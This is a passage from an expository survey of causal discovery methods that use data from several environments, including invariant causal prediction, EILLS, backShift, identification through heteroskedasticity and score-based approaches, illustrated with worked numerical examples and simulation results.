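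Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, notes that Haavelmo already knew that causes lead to invariance. Hoover's study of money and prices inferred causes from invariance before ICP, although Bühlmann says that this reverse step received no attention until then. The study covered two variables and offered no general procedure for many.

### The assumption and the procedure

The basic version of ICP is linear. It assumes that in every environment e

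Yᵉ = μ + γ*·Xᵉ + εᵉ

where the coefficients γ* are non-zero only for the predictors in some set S*. The noise εᵉ must be independent of the predictors in S* and have the same distribution in every environment. The predictors themselves can have any distribution. In a linear structural causal model without cycles, the parents of Y form such a set if no hidden confounder affects both Y and its causes, and no environment changes the equation for Y.

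The procedure has three steps:

1. For every set S of predictors, including the empty set, test whether the regression of Y on S is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Report the variables that appear in all of them.

Peters and colleagues offer two tests. One fits the regression to all environments but one and checks whether its prediction errors in the remaining environment are larger than expected by chance. The other, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals across environments.

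The example is the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, with all coefficients and noise variances equal to 1. The table gives the regression coefficients for each set of predictors, followed by the residual variance. The last three columns each show the results when one noise variance changes from 1 to 4.

| Predictors | Original | Variance of X₁ is 4 | Noise variance of X₂ is 4 | Noise variance of Y is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
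| none | residual 2 | residual 5 | residual 2 | residual 5 |
| X₁ | 1; residual 1 | 1; residual 1 | 1; residual 1 | 1; residual 4 |
| X₂ | 0.67; residual 0.67 | 0.83; residual 0.83 | 0.33; residual 1.33 | 0.83; residual 0.83 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5; residual 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5; residual 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2; residual 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8; residual 0.8 |

Suppose the researcher has data from the original environment and the one in which X₁ varies more. The empty set fails because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, and {X₂} fails because its coefficient changes. {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} both pass. X₁ is the only variable in both sets, so ICP correctly reports X₁.

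The set {X₁, X₂} passes the invariance test even though X₂ is an effect of Y. Once we condition on X₁, the change in its variance no longer matters, and X₂ depends on Y in the same way across environments. Invariance alone therefore does not show that a set contains only causes, which is why ICP takes the intersection of all the sets that pass.

If only the noise of X₂ changes, {X₁} passes, but so does the empty set, because the distribution of Y does not change. The intersection is empty, so ICP identifies no causes. With all three environments (the original and the two just described), only {X₁} passes.

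### Why the output contains only true causes

Peters and colleagues prove their main theorem in two lines. Let Ŝ be the output and α the probability that the test wrongly rejects an invariant set.

- If S* passes, it is one of the sets in the intersection, so Ŝ cannot contain anything outside S*.
- S* is invariant, so it passes with probability at least 1 − α.

So P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α. With α = 0.05, the chance that the output includes any false cause is at most 5 per cent.

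ICP may run thousands of tests, but it needs no correction for multiple testing because its guarantee depends only on the test of S*. If other sets pass by mistake, the output can only shrink. The theorem doesn't require faithfulness, and researchers don't have to establish beforehand that the parents are identifiable. With a single environment, for example, the empty set passes trivially, so ICP identifies no parents.

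The same tests give confidence intervals for the causal coefficients. For each set of variables that passes, one calculates the usual regression intervals from the pooled data and sets the coefficients of all variables outside the set to zero. The union of these results over all passing sets covers the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

Researchers can also create environments by splitting one dataset on a variable that Y does not affect. Peters and colleagues did this with data on 4,739 American school pupils to find what causes pupils to obtain a bachelor's degree. They compared pupils who lived less than 10 miles from a four-year college with those who lived further away, assuming that distance has no direct influence on the outcome. Of the 8,192 possible sets of predictors, 1,565 passed the invariance test. The 90 per cent confidence intervals excluded zero for only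 two effects, a positive effect of test scores and a negative effect of having a father without a college degree. Both are plausible, but the true causes are unknown.

### When it finds all the parents

An empty output never violates the guarantee, so the theorem says nothing about how many parents ICP finds. Peters and colleagues prove that with unlimited data it finds all of them in linear Gaussian systems if there is an observational environment and one of the following holds:

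- For each predictor, some environment has a hard intervention on that predictor alone, which sets it to a value other than its usual mean.
- For each predictor, some environment changes the mean or variance of that predictor's noise alone.
- One further environment disturbs the noise of all the predictors at once, multiplying each by, or adding to each, its own independent random quantity with a continuous distribution.

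With one intervention per environment, ten predictors require eleven environments. With simultaneous disturbances, two environments are enough.

Separate interventions rule out any set S that omits a parent of Y. The residual of Y for such a set contains some predictors with non-zero weights, and at least one of them, Xₖ, does not affect any of the others. An intervention on Xₖ alone changes its contribution to the residual and leaves the other contributions unchanged. The distribution of the residual therefore changes, so S cannot pass. Since Xₖ may be a different variable for each wrong set, the theorem requires an intervention on every predictor.

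The requirement about the mean rules out cases where effects cancel exactly. Suppose a one-unit increase in A or B raises Y by one unit, a one-unit increase in A also lowers B by one unit, and A has the same mean-zero distribution as the noise of B. Setting either A or B to zero then leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the empty set passes and ICP finds neither parent, even though there was an intervention on each.

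These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. If one parent of Y receives an arrow from every other parent, intervening on that parent alone is enough to identify all of Y's parents, except for special values of the coefficients. Intervening on an effect of Y can only show that the effect is not a parent of Y.

### When the response variable's own mechanism changes

In the last column of the table, the noise variance of Y has changed, and no set of predictors gives the same regression as in the original environment, so ICP returns no causes. Peters and colleagues show that this happens generally under faithfulness, given enough data. They also show that when a hidden confounder breaks the basic assumption, the output still contains only direct or indirect causes of Y, under faithfulness and with unlimited data.

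With a small sample, ICP could report X₂, an effect of Y, as a cause of Y. The coefficient and the residual variance for {X₂} both rise only from 0.67 to 0.83, while the residual variance for {X₁} quadruples. A test with little data could therefore reject every set except {X₂}.

If the researcher can assume that the mechanism of Y changed in at most V environments, they can relax the test so that a set passes if it is invariant across all but V of the environments, whichever ones those are. The true parents still pass with the required probability, but more wrong sets also pass, so the output tends to be smaller.

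### Few false causes, but fewer complete answers

Peters and colleagues compared ICP with other methods in 100 simulated scenarios, each with 1,000 datasets. The systems were linear and Gaussian, with 5 to 40 variables. Each dataset had 100 to 500 observations from the undisturbed system and 100 to 500 from a second environment. Interventions in the second environment changed the noise of one or many variables and sometimes the coefficients, and they could even target the response variable.

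ICP kept the rate of false selections at the intended 0.05, and often below it. Every competing method reached 0.4 or more in some scenarios, and none offers a comparable guarantee. These methods included GIES, with and without the list of intervention targets; its observational counterpart, GES; and LiNGAM, which finds causal directions by assuming linear equations with non-Gaussian noise.

The ranking changed when the criterion was recovering exactly the right set of parents. LiNGAM did best in 54 scenarios, ICP in 23, GIES with known targets in 14 and GES in 3. LiNGAM's success is surprising because it relies on non-Gaussian noise, and the noise was Gaussian in each environment. However, pooling two Gaussian distributions with different variances gives a non-Gaussian one. Peters and colleagues note that no theory justifies using LiNGAM in this way. Even so, its results show that ICP's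 caution can make it miss parents. ICP suits a researcher who needs to avoid false causes, for example because each claim leads to an expensive experiment, but it is less suitable for someone who needs a complete list.

### Curved relations

The linear version can lose its guarantee when the true relation is not linear. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, give an example in which the mean of X₁ differs between environments and

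Y = X₁ + 0.5X₁² + U

X₂ = 0.5X₁² − X₁ + Y + V

where U and V are independent Gaussian noise terms with equal variance. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X₂ = X₁² + U + V, and therefore

Y = X₁ + 0.5X₂ + 0.5(U − V).

U − V is independent of both X₁ and X₂, so a linear regression of Y on X₁ and X₂ is the same in every environment. The relation between X₁ and Y is curved, so the slope of a straight line fitted to it changes when the mean of X₁ changes. {X₁, X₂} is the only set that passes, so linear ICP reports X₂ as a cause although it is an effect. This happens only if the coefficients match exactly, so it should be rare. In a milder example, linear ICP picks an indirect cause instead of the direct ones.

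Nonlinear ICP instead tests whether Y is independent of the environment variable given the predictors in S. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six such tests. The most robust fits a flexible regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same distribution in each environment. This only partly solves the problem with curved relations. Shah and Peters proved in 2018 that no useful test of conditional independence is valid without further assumptions, so the guarantee depends on how well the chosen test suits the data. All the tests were also poor at detecting causes when Y had more than two parents.

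### Getting more out of the sets that pass

Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied nonlinear ICP to United Nations data on fertility, with continents as environments. This assumes that the continent affects fertility only through the nine predictors, which they admit is debatable. Three sets passed:

- under-five mortality;
- infant mortality, imports and urban population;
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita.

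No variable appears in all three sets, so ICP returns the empty set. But every set contains either infant mortality or under-five mortality, which are so closely correlated that one can stand in for the other. So at least one of them is a parent of fertility, with the usual confidence. Heinze-Deml and colleagues call such a group a *defining set* because it shares at least one variable with every set that passes, and no smaller part of it does.

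They also used the models that passed to predict how fertility changed between 1973 and 2008 in countries on a continent left out of the analysis. Intervals with a nominal coverage of 80 per cent contained the true change in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent for a random forest, a standard prediction method, that used all nine predictors. ICP's intervals are a union over several models, which tends to make them wider and so more likely to contain the true change. The result is evidence that ICP's intervals don't understate uncertainty, but not that its predictions are more precise.

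Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, generalise the idea of a defining set by giving a lower bound on the number of true parents in any group of predictors, R. The bound is the smallest number of predictors that R shares with any set that passes, and it is valid if S* is among those sets. With probability at least 1 − α, the bound holds for all groups at once, so researchers can choose R after seeing the data. It requires no new assumptions and retains everything that ICP reports.

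In one of Li and Goeman's simulations, eight of ten predictors were parents and α was 0.2. ICP reported only variable 4, while the bounds showed that at least three of the variables 1, 4, 6 and 9 were parents. Of those four, 1, 4 and 9 were parents. Li and Goeman describe this as a relatively extreme example.

A looser guarantee limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false causes among those reported. In the same simulation, it allowed a list of seven variables, five of which were parents. Two errors in seven exceeds the 20 per cent limit, but that limit applies to the average over many datasets.

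Both methods help with ICP's caution, but neither makes up for a lack of informative environments. If the empty set passes the invariance test, it shares no variables with any group, so the bounds are uninformative.

Li and Goeman also change the method to report all the predictors as causes when every set fails, whereas the original reports none. The theorem still holds because, under its assumptions, the probability that all sets fail is at most α. But all sets may also fail because the mechanism of Y has changed, and then the original rule is much safer.

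### Choosing the invariant set that predicts best

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, replace the tests and the intersection with a single optimisation. Their method, EILLS, chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σₑ E[(Yᵉ − β·Xᵉ)²] + γ Σⱼ [1 if βⱼ ≠ 0, otherwise 0] · Σₑ (E[(Yᵉ − β·Xᵉ) Xⱼᵉ])²

The left-hand sum is the ordinary prediction error. The rest penalizes each predictor in use that correlates with the residuals in some environment. This penalty is zero only if β is the best linear fit, for the chosen predictors, in each environment separately. With a large enough γ, EILLS therefore selects the invariant set that predicts Y best.

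A predictor may correlate with the noise of Y, for example because it is an effect of Y. EILLS finds the true coefficients if adding any such predictor to the regression makes the coefficients differ between environments. Two environments can be enough. Fan and colleagues also prove that the error shrinks with sample size at the best rate possible for linear regression. Invariant risk minimization, a related approach for learned features, was introduced without such a guarantee.

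The chain X₁ → Y → X₂ shows how the two methods differ with unlimited data from the original environment and one other.

| What changes | ICP reports | EILLS selects |
|---|---|---|
| variance of X₁ | X₁ | X₁ and X₂ |
| noise variance of X₂ | nothing | X₁ |
| noise variance of Y | nothing | X₁ |

When the noise of X₂ changes, the empty set and {X₁} both have invariant coefficients, and EILLS selects {X₁} because it predicts Y better. EILLS still works when the noise variance of Y changes, because it requires only the coefficients to stay the same, not the whole noise distribution. But when only X₁ changes, {X₁, X₂} is also invariant and has half the residual variance of {X₁}, so EILLS includes X₂, an effect of Y, among the causes.

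Fan and colleagues say that their condition for finding the true coefficients is weaker than ICP's, but in this example each method succeeds in a case where the other fails. When the environments are uninformative, ICP reports too few causes, while EILLS can report an effect of Y as a cause without warning. EILLS is the better choice only if the researcher has reason to think the mechanisms of Y's effects have changed.

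### Why the search is slow

With p predictors there are 2ᵖ sets to test, more than a billion for p = 30. ICP can stop early if the sets that have passed share no variable, as happens whenever the empty set passes, but then it identifies no causes. Researchers can first use a standard regression method to discard unpromising predictors. If that step keeps all the parents with probability at least 1 − α, the overall guarantee falls to 1 − 2α. The number of sets is also a problem for EILLS, because its penalty depends on which coefficients are exactly zero.

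*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows why a better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this in general. It proves that, for linear regression in two environments with all variances and covariances known exactly, it is *NP-hard* to decide whether any non-empty set of predictors has the same non-zero coefficients in both. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can decide this in every case in a time that grows only as a power of the number of predictors.

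The proof translates 3SAT, a well-known hard puzzle, into a regression problem. The puzzle is a list of k clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause. The three variables in a clause can take eight combinations of values, seven of which satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create one predictor for each satisfying combination in each clause, plus one extra, for a total of 7k + 1.

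In the first environment, the predictors are uncorrelated and every coefficient is 1. In the second, two predictors have an added correlation if they stand for contradictory choices or for different ways of satisfying the same clause. These correlations move the coefficients away from 1. The extra predictor's covariances bring the coefficients back to 1 only if the set contains that predictor and exactly k others, no two of which conflict. Such a set picks one way of satisfying each clause, without contradictions, so it is a solution to the puzzle. An algorithm that could quickly tell whether an invariant set exists could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

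The problem is hard even when the covariances are known exactly, so larger samples do not help. It remains hard when there is at most one non-empty invariant set and EILLS's identification condition holds, and when an approximate answer is enough. Gu and colleagues extend the result to the stricter form of invariance that ICP uses. But the result concerns the worst case, and the proof uses highly artificial covariances, so real problems may often be easier.

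Gu and colleagues also propose a faster method for problems with a simpler structure. It minimises

average prediction error + γ Σⱼ wₖ(j) |βⱼ|

The weight wₖ(j) measures how unstable predictor j is. For every set of at most k predictors that includes j, one measures how much the best linear prediction of Y from that set varies between environments. The weight is the smallest of these values. A predictor in an invariant set of at most k predictors therefore has weight zero and receives no penalty. With p predictors, the number of sets to check grows roughly as pᵏ instead of 2ᵖ. For example, 30 predictors and k = 2 give 465 sets.

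With a large enough γ, the method recovers the true coefficients if EILLS's identification condition holds and every parent belongs to an invariant set of at most k predictors. For k = 1, the second condition holds if the parents are uncorrelated with one another in every environment. It always holds if k is at least the number of parents, but the search is then slow again when there are many parents. The relaxation gains speed by assuming that the parents can be checked in small groups, which a researcher usually cannot verify in advance.

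A smaller γ keeps some of the unstable predictors, which can improve predictions in environments similar to the ones observed. Gu and colleagues tested this on the daily returns of two property stocks, choosing γ on a separate period. They measured R², the share of variance that the predictions explain, in the worst of four later periods. This worst-period R² averaged 0.13 for one stock and 0.05 for the other. Three of the four rival methods had negative values for both stocks, meaning they did worse than always predicting the average. The results show a gain in the stability of predictions, but not whether the method selected the right variables, because nobody knows the true causes of the returns.

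## Can changes in noise alone identify the graph, and how few environments are enough?

Invariant causal prediction fails when the noise variance of Y changes. But changes in noise can help identify the graph if only the coefficients have to stay fixed. In Simon's two-equation example, changing the variance of the cause altered the coefficient in the reversed equation but not in the true one. Economists turned this asymmetry into a method for estimating effects, and later researchers extended it to whole graphs, hidden confounders and nonlinear mechanisms.

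### Two periods with different variances

Economic variables often affect each other within a single measurement period. Suppose that two financial returns, X and Y, follow

X = aY + U,  Y = bX + V

where the noise terms U and V are uncorrelated. There are four unknowns: a, b and the two noise variances. Data from one period provide only three numbers, namely the variance of X, the variance of Y and their covariance, so infinitely many values of a and b fit.

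Rigobon (2003), in *Identification Through Heteroskedasticity*, showed that a second period with different noise variances (heteroskedasticity) can supply the missing information. If a and b stay the same, the second period adds three equations but only two unknowns, for a total of six equations in six unknowns. With two periods, larger systems also have as many equations as unknowns. Macroeconomists now use this approach routinely.

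One ambiguity remains, because the first equation can be rearranged to give Y in terms of X, and the second to give X in terms of Y. The rearranged pair has coefficients 1/b and 1/a and fits the data equally well. If the graph has no cycles, at least one of a and b is zero, so this rearrangement is impossible.

As in the Gaussian models of Gamella and colleagues, the variances must also change in different proportions. Lewis (2018), in *Robust Inference in Models Identified via Heteroskedasticity*, showed that standard statistical inference becomes unreliable when the variances change very little or almost in proportion. He proposed two tests for this problem and inference methods that remain valid when it occurs.

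### Cancelling a constant hidden confounder

Rigobon also considered unobserved shocks that affect several variables at once. Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues (2015), in *backShift*, developed a method for linear systems that allows such confounding, as well as feedback loops, provided that the confounding is the same in every environment. In environment e, the variables follow

xᵉ = Bxᵉ + ε + cᵉ

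The entry in row i and column j of the matrix B is the direct effect of Xⱼ on Xᵢ. The noise ε has the same covariance matrix, Σ, in every environment, and hidden confounders appear as non-zero entries off its diagonal. The term cᵉ is an extra random disturbance whose strength differs between environments. Its components must be uncorrelated with ε and with one another, so its covariance matrix, Dᵉ, is diagonal. The variables it affects need not be known.

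Moving Bxᵉ to the left gives (I − B)xᵉ = ε + cᵉ, where I is the identity matrix. If Cᵉ is the covariance matrix of the observed variables, then

(I − B) Cᵉ (I − B)ᵀ = Σ + Dᵉ.

Subtracting the same equation for a reference environment, 0, removes Σ:

(I − B)(Cᵉ − C⁰)(I − B)ᵀ = Dᵉ − D⁰.

The right-hand side is diagonal, so the correct B must make the left-hand side diagonal for every environment.

For example, suppose X₁ causes X₂ with coefficient 2, both noise variances are 1, and a hidden confounder gives the noise terms a covariance of 0.5. Environment A raises the noise variance of X₁ by 3, and environment B raises that of X₂ by 1.

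| | Original | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of X₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Covariance of X₁ and X₂ | 2.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Variance of X₂ | 7 | 19 | 8 |
| Regression slope of X₂ on X₁ | 2.5 | 2.125 | 2.5 |

Regression overstates the effect in every environment because of the confounder. Subtracting the original covariance matrix from that of A gives

[[3, 6], [6, 12]].

The covariance rises by 6 and the variance of X₁ by 3, so the slope computed from these changes is 6/3 = 2, the true effect.

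This calculation assumes that X₁ causes X₂, but the reversed graph also fits. If X₂ causes X₁ with coefficient 0.5, the noise of X₁ is X₁ − 0.5X₂. Between the original environment and A, the variance of this noise changes by 3 − 6 + 3 = 0 and its covariance with X₂ changes by 6 − 6 = 0. The reversed graph therefore explains the data with a single disturbance that raises the noise variance of X₂ by 12. Many models with feedback also fit.

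Environment B, where only the variance of X₂ changes, by 1, rules all of these out. On the reversed graph, the covariance between the two noise terms would have to change by −0.5, but the model requires it to stay fixed. More generally, if X₂ had any effect on X₁, the disturbance to X₂ would also reach X₁, but the variance of X₁ does not change.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that B is identifiable exactly when no two variables have disturbance variances that change in the same proportion across all environments, so every variable's disturbance variance must change in at least one environment. At least three environments are necessary, and three are almost always enough if the strengths of the disturbances vary independently. Rigobon needed only two because uncorrelated noise also makes (I − B)C⁰(I − B)ᵀ diagonal, which adds a constraint. Hidden confounding removes that constraint,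 so another environment is needed to replace it.

Feedback creates the same ambiguity as in Rigobon's equations. To resolve it, Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that the product of the coefficients around any loop is below 1 in absolute value. If a loop between two variables has the product ab, rearranging the equations changes the product to 1/(ab), so only one version can satisfy the condition.

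With real data, no B makes every difference exactly diagonal, so backShift looks for the B that makes the off-diagonal entries as small as possible. Entries that remain large are a sign that the model is wrong. But with only three environments, there are as many unknowns as equations, so a wrong model may still fit. Adding a fourth environment makes this check more informative.

In simulations with ten environments and a cyclic graph, backShift recovered the correct graph from samples of 1,000 when the disturbances were strong. With hidden confounders, it added two false arrows, which disappeared when the disturbances were 50 per cent stronger. It also added a few false arrows when the disturbances were weaker. LING, a method for cyclic graphs that relies on non-Gaussian noise, was less accurate except when the disturbances were weak or absent.

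The method also estimates which variables each environment disturbed. Rothenhäusler and colleagues applied it to daily returns of the NASDAQ, S&P 500 and DAX stock indices from 2000 to 2012, using overlapping blocks of 61 days as environments. It traced the dot-com crash to technology shares, the 2008 crisis to American shares and the August 2011 decline to European shares. These results match the usual accounts of the three downturns, but they do not show whether the estimated effects between the indices are correct.

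In 2019, Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen applied the same cancellation to a single response variable in a method called the *causal Dantzig*. It looks for coefficients that keep the covariance between each predictor and the residual the same in every environment, even if that covariance is not zero. In the example, with X₂ as the response, the original environment and A are enough to give the correct coefficient, 2. Unlike ICP, this method allows hidden confounding and does not need to search through sets of predictors. But the disturbances must not affect the response variable. With X₁ as the response, the same data would give X₂ a coefficient of 0.5, even though X₂ does not cause X₁.

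### When the hidden confounder changes

Ni points out that the cancellation fails if the confounding or the coefficients change between environments. If environment A had also raised the covariance of the noise terms from 0.5 to 1, the slope based on the changes would be 6.5/3, or about 2.17.

Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, study what two environments can reveal in such cases. They assume that the researcher already knows the direction and wants only the size of the effect. A treatment T affects an outcome Y, and a hidden confounder H affects both:

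T = αH + noise,  Y = βT + γH + noise

The effect β is the same in both environments, and exactly one other part of the model changes.

If it is the noise of T, a ratio of changes gives β, as in the example above. The *moments* of a variable are the averages of its powers, so the second moment is the average of T² and the third is the average of T³. Kivva and colleagues find the lowest power k for which the average of Tᵏ differs between the environments, and calculate

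β = change in the average of Y·Tᵏ⁻¹ / change in the average of Tᵏ.

When the means are zero and k = 2, this is the change in covariance divided by the change in variance. Higher powers make it possible to use environments where T has the same variance but a differently shaped distribution.

If the distribution of H changes instead, the same ratio gives β + γ/α, because the confounder now causes the change in T. With α = γ = 1 and β = 2, for example, the ratio is 3. To remove the excess, multiply T by this ratio and subtract Y. The parts that depend on H cancel, leaving

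(γ/α) × noise of T − noise of Y.

This quantity and T now share only the noise of T. If that noise is not Gaussian, higher moments, unlike variances and covariances alone, determine how strongly it enters each of them, which gives γ/α and therefore β.

A researcher who does not know which part changed can still tell from the data whether it was α or γ, and in either case β is identifiable under mild further conditions. But the researcher cannot distinguish a change in the noise of T from a change in H, which leaves two candidate values for β. If both change, two environments do not identify β. A change in the noise of Y alone does not help either. In simulations, Kivva and colleagues' estimates converged on the true effect, while ordinary regression remained biased.

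### Nonlinear mechanisms with Gaussian noise

BackShift relies on linear equations. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) proves a similar result for nonlinear mechanisms. A base environment and two auxiliary environments are enough to identify an acyclic graph with any number of variables. The theorem assumes that there are no hidden confounders, that the noise is Gaussian with variances that differ between environments, and that the functions are the same in every environment.

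The structural equations together form one function, f, that turns the noise terms U₁, …, U_d into the observed variables X₁, …, X_d. Montagna assumes that f is smooth and invertible, so the observed values determine the noise values. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the noise terms with respect to the observed variables. The standard formula for changing variables in a density then gives

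log pᵉ(x) = Σⱼ log pᵉ(uⱼ) + log |det J(x)|.

The last term describes how f stretches or compresses the space of possible values. It depends only on f, so it cancels when we subtract one environment's expression from another's.

The next step is to take second derivatives at the point where every noise term equals its mean. A Gaussian density peaks at its mean, so its first derivative is zero there, which removes the terms that involve the curvature of f. If Hᵉ is the matrix of second derivatives of log pᵉ(x) at this point, then

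H⁰ − Hᵉ = Jᵀ Ωᵉ J.

Ωᵉ is diagonal, and its entry for Uⱼ is the inverse variance of Uⱼ in environment e minus its inverse variance in the base environment.

This has the same form as the backShift equation. In a linear system, J is I − B. In a nonlinear system, the values of J vary from point to point, but the off-diagonal entry Jᵢⱼ is zero everywhere if Xⱼ is not a parent of Xᵢ. The pattern of zeros in J at a single point therefore gives the graph, provided that no parent's effect happens to be zero there.

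One auxiliary environment gives one matrix, which many choices of J can make diagonal. Two give a pair of matrices, from which we can calculate

(H⁰ − H¹)⁻¹(H⁰ − H²) = J⁻¹(Ω¹)⁻¹Ω²J.

If the diagonal entries of (Ω¹)⁻¹Ω² are all different, the eigenvectors of this matrix determine J up to the order and scale of its rows. Acyclicity then fixes the order. The entries are all different unless the inverse variances of two noise terms change in proportion. Every noise variance must also change in both auxiliary environments. With more environments, one can divide them into two groups and sum the differences within each group.

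Both methods need three environments, but BackShift uses the extra one to remove confounding, while Montagna's method uses it to remove the unknown stretching term. Montagna's method would not remove constant confounding, because a constant covariance does not cancel in the second derivatives of log densities.

Montagna notes that the noise does not strictly have to be Gaussian. The argument holds at any point where the log density of every noise term has zero slope in all environments, and holds approximately where the slopes are small.

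To test the theorem, Montagna simulated pairs of variables with 2,000 observations per environment. Some of the mechanisms were complicated, such as

X₂ = U₁² arctan(U₂) + U₂³,

and data from one environment could not have revealed their direction. With three environments, the algorithm was nearly always right over 50 repetitions, and using six or nine did not consistently help. In linear systems it found the causal order of up to 50 variables from three environments. In nonlinear systems its accuracy fell quickly as variables were added, and Montagna tested no more than five. Estimating second derivatives of a density from data is difficult, so a small number of environments does not guarantee accurate results.

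### Removing the Gaussian assumption

Montagna and Locatello proved that three environments are also enough when the noise can have any smooth, strictly positive density. They use only first derivatives of the log density, known as the *score*. As before, the stretching term cancels when we subtract environment e from the base environment. The difference in scores for Xᵢ is

Δᵢᵉ = Σⱼ (∂uⱼ/∂xᵢ) · gⱼᵉ(uⱼ)

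where gⱼᵉ is the derivative of log p⁰(uⱼ) − log pᵉ(uⱼ). The noise value uⱼ depends only on Xⱼ and its parents, so the sum contains one term for Xᵢ itself and one for each of its children.

If Xᵢ has no children, only its own term remains. The factor ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ may be a complicated function of all the parents of Xᵢ, but it is the same in both auxiliary environments. Dividing one score difference by the other therefore removes it:

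Rᵢ = Δᵢ¹ / Δᵢ² = gᵢ¹(uᵢ) / gᵢ²(uᵢ).

If Xᵢ has no children, this ratio depends only on Xᵢ's own noise, which is independent of all the other variables, so the ratio is independent of them too. If Xᵢ has children, their noise normally enters the ratio and makes it depend on other variables. We can therefore find a childless variable, remove it and repeat until we have ordered all the variables. We then use independence tests to determine which arrows exist.

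Consider X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = 2X₁ + U₂, where the noise terms U₁ and U₂ are Gaussian with mean zero and there is no confounding. The variances of U₁ and U₂ are 1 and 1 in the base environment, 2 and 4 in environment 1, and 4 and 2 in environment 2.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference for X₂ | −0.75u₂ | −0.5u₂ | 1.5 |
| Score difference for X₁ | −0.5u₁ + 1.5u₂ | −0.75u₁ + u₂ | varies |

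The ratio for X₂ is always 1.5, so it is independent of X₁. The ratio for X₁ is 0.67 when u₂ = 0 and 1.5 when u₁ = 0. X₂ must therefore come last.

If both variances had doubled in environment 1 and quadrupled in environment 2, both ratios would be 0.67 at every point, and the order would remain unknown. Montagna and Locatello exclude such cases with a sufficient-variability condition. They prove that if a smooth parametric model satisfies this condition for at least one choice of parameters, the condition fails only on a measure-zero set of parameters. Near-violations can still matter in practice, however, as Lewis's results show for the linear case.

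The proof also assumes that faithfulness holds for the ratios as well as the observed variables. Under this assumption, if a child's noise enters the ratio for Xᵢ, the ratio is statistically dependent on that child. Montagna and Locatello prove that the assumption holds for almost all parameters in a linear Gaussian system with two variables.

Their algorithm, MCD, uses a more stable version of the ratio, because dividing by a score difference close to zero magnifies errors. They tested it on random graphs with 3 to 20 variables, using a mixture of linear functions and random neural networks, with 3,000 observations from each of three environments. The estimated order reversed about 10 per cent of the arrows with three variables and 30 per cent with 20 (roughly 14 of about 48 arrows on average), compared with the 50 per cent expected from a random order.

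Accuracy was similar for linear and nonlinear functions, and it did not clearly improve with five or seven environments. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 2,000 observations per environment helped considerably more. Four methods designed for a single environment did no better than chance, but the simulated systems violated those methods' assumptions. The comparison did not include backShift or any other method for multiple environments.

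These simulations support the claim that three environments can be enough for nonlinear systems larger than those Montagna tested. They don't support the extension to other noise distributions, because their noise was also Gaussian. Montagna and Locatello present MCD mainly as a check on the theory and leave more practical algorithms to future work.

### From the graph to counterfactuals

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as how many people a certain restaurant would have employed if the minimum wage had not risen. We need more than the graph to answer it, because we have to work out the restaurant's noise values from what happened, change the wage and recalculate employment with the same noise values.

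Montagna and Locatello prove that their three environments identify enough of f to do this. In any two models that fit all three environments, each noise term in one is an invertible function of the matching noise term in the other, and this relabelling doesn't change the answer. In the example above, if X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 3, the noise value for X₂ is 3 − 2 = 1, so X₂ would have been 1 if X₁ had been 0. A model whose noise term is the cube of this one, and which takes the cube root before using it, gives the same answer.

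The proof goes through the variables in causal order. The first variable depends only on its own noise, so the two models can differ only in how they label that noise. For the second variable, the noise in the other model might depend on both U₁ and U₂. It must be independent of U₁, and for any fixed value of U₁ it must either always rise or always fall with U₂. Only one rising function and one falling function turn the distribution of U₂ into a given distribution. The function must therefore be the same for every value of U₁, so the other model's noise depends only on U₂. The same argument applies to each later variable.

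The extra environments are needed only to find the causal order. Once the order is known, the result follows from invertibility and independent noise. Because f is smooth and invertible, employment either rises with its noise term at every wage or falls with it at every wage. This means that if a restaurant employs more people than 90 per cent of restaurants with the same values of all the other causes, it would have to keep that rank under any other minimum wage.

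Real restaurants may not behave like this. If some depend more on cheap labour than others for reasons missing from the data, a higher wage will change their ranking. Montagna and Locatello urge caution about assuming acyclicity and no hidden confounders, since the result depends heavily on these assumptions.

### Why every noise term has to change

The methods that count shifts work best when some mechanisms change and others stay the same. The theorems in this section instead require every noise term to change, because they hold different things fixed. The table continues the example with noise variances of (1, 1), (2, 4) and (4, 2).

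| | Base | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance of X₁ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Noise variance of X₂ | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Coefficient if X₁ causes X₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coefficient if X₂ causes X₁ | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Both P(X₁) and P(X₂ | X₁) differ between every pair of environments, and so do P(X₂) and P(X₁ | X₂). The Mechanism Shift Score treats each conditional distribution as a whole, so it is six for each graph and cannot distinguish them.

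If we assume instead that the function stays fixed, the true coefficient is 2 in every environment, while the reversed one changes between them. When a noise term changes, we can see how the system passes that noise on to other variables. We cannot learn this from a noise term that never changes, which is why we could not rule out the reversed graph from environment A alone in the backShift example.

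This is also why the number of environments needed does not have to grow with the number of variables, whereas the number of hard interventions does in the worst case. A single environment can change every noise term at once. Nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover the noise terms without assuming an acyclic graph, generally needs more environments as variables are added.

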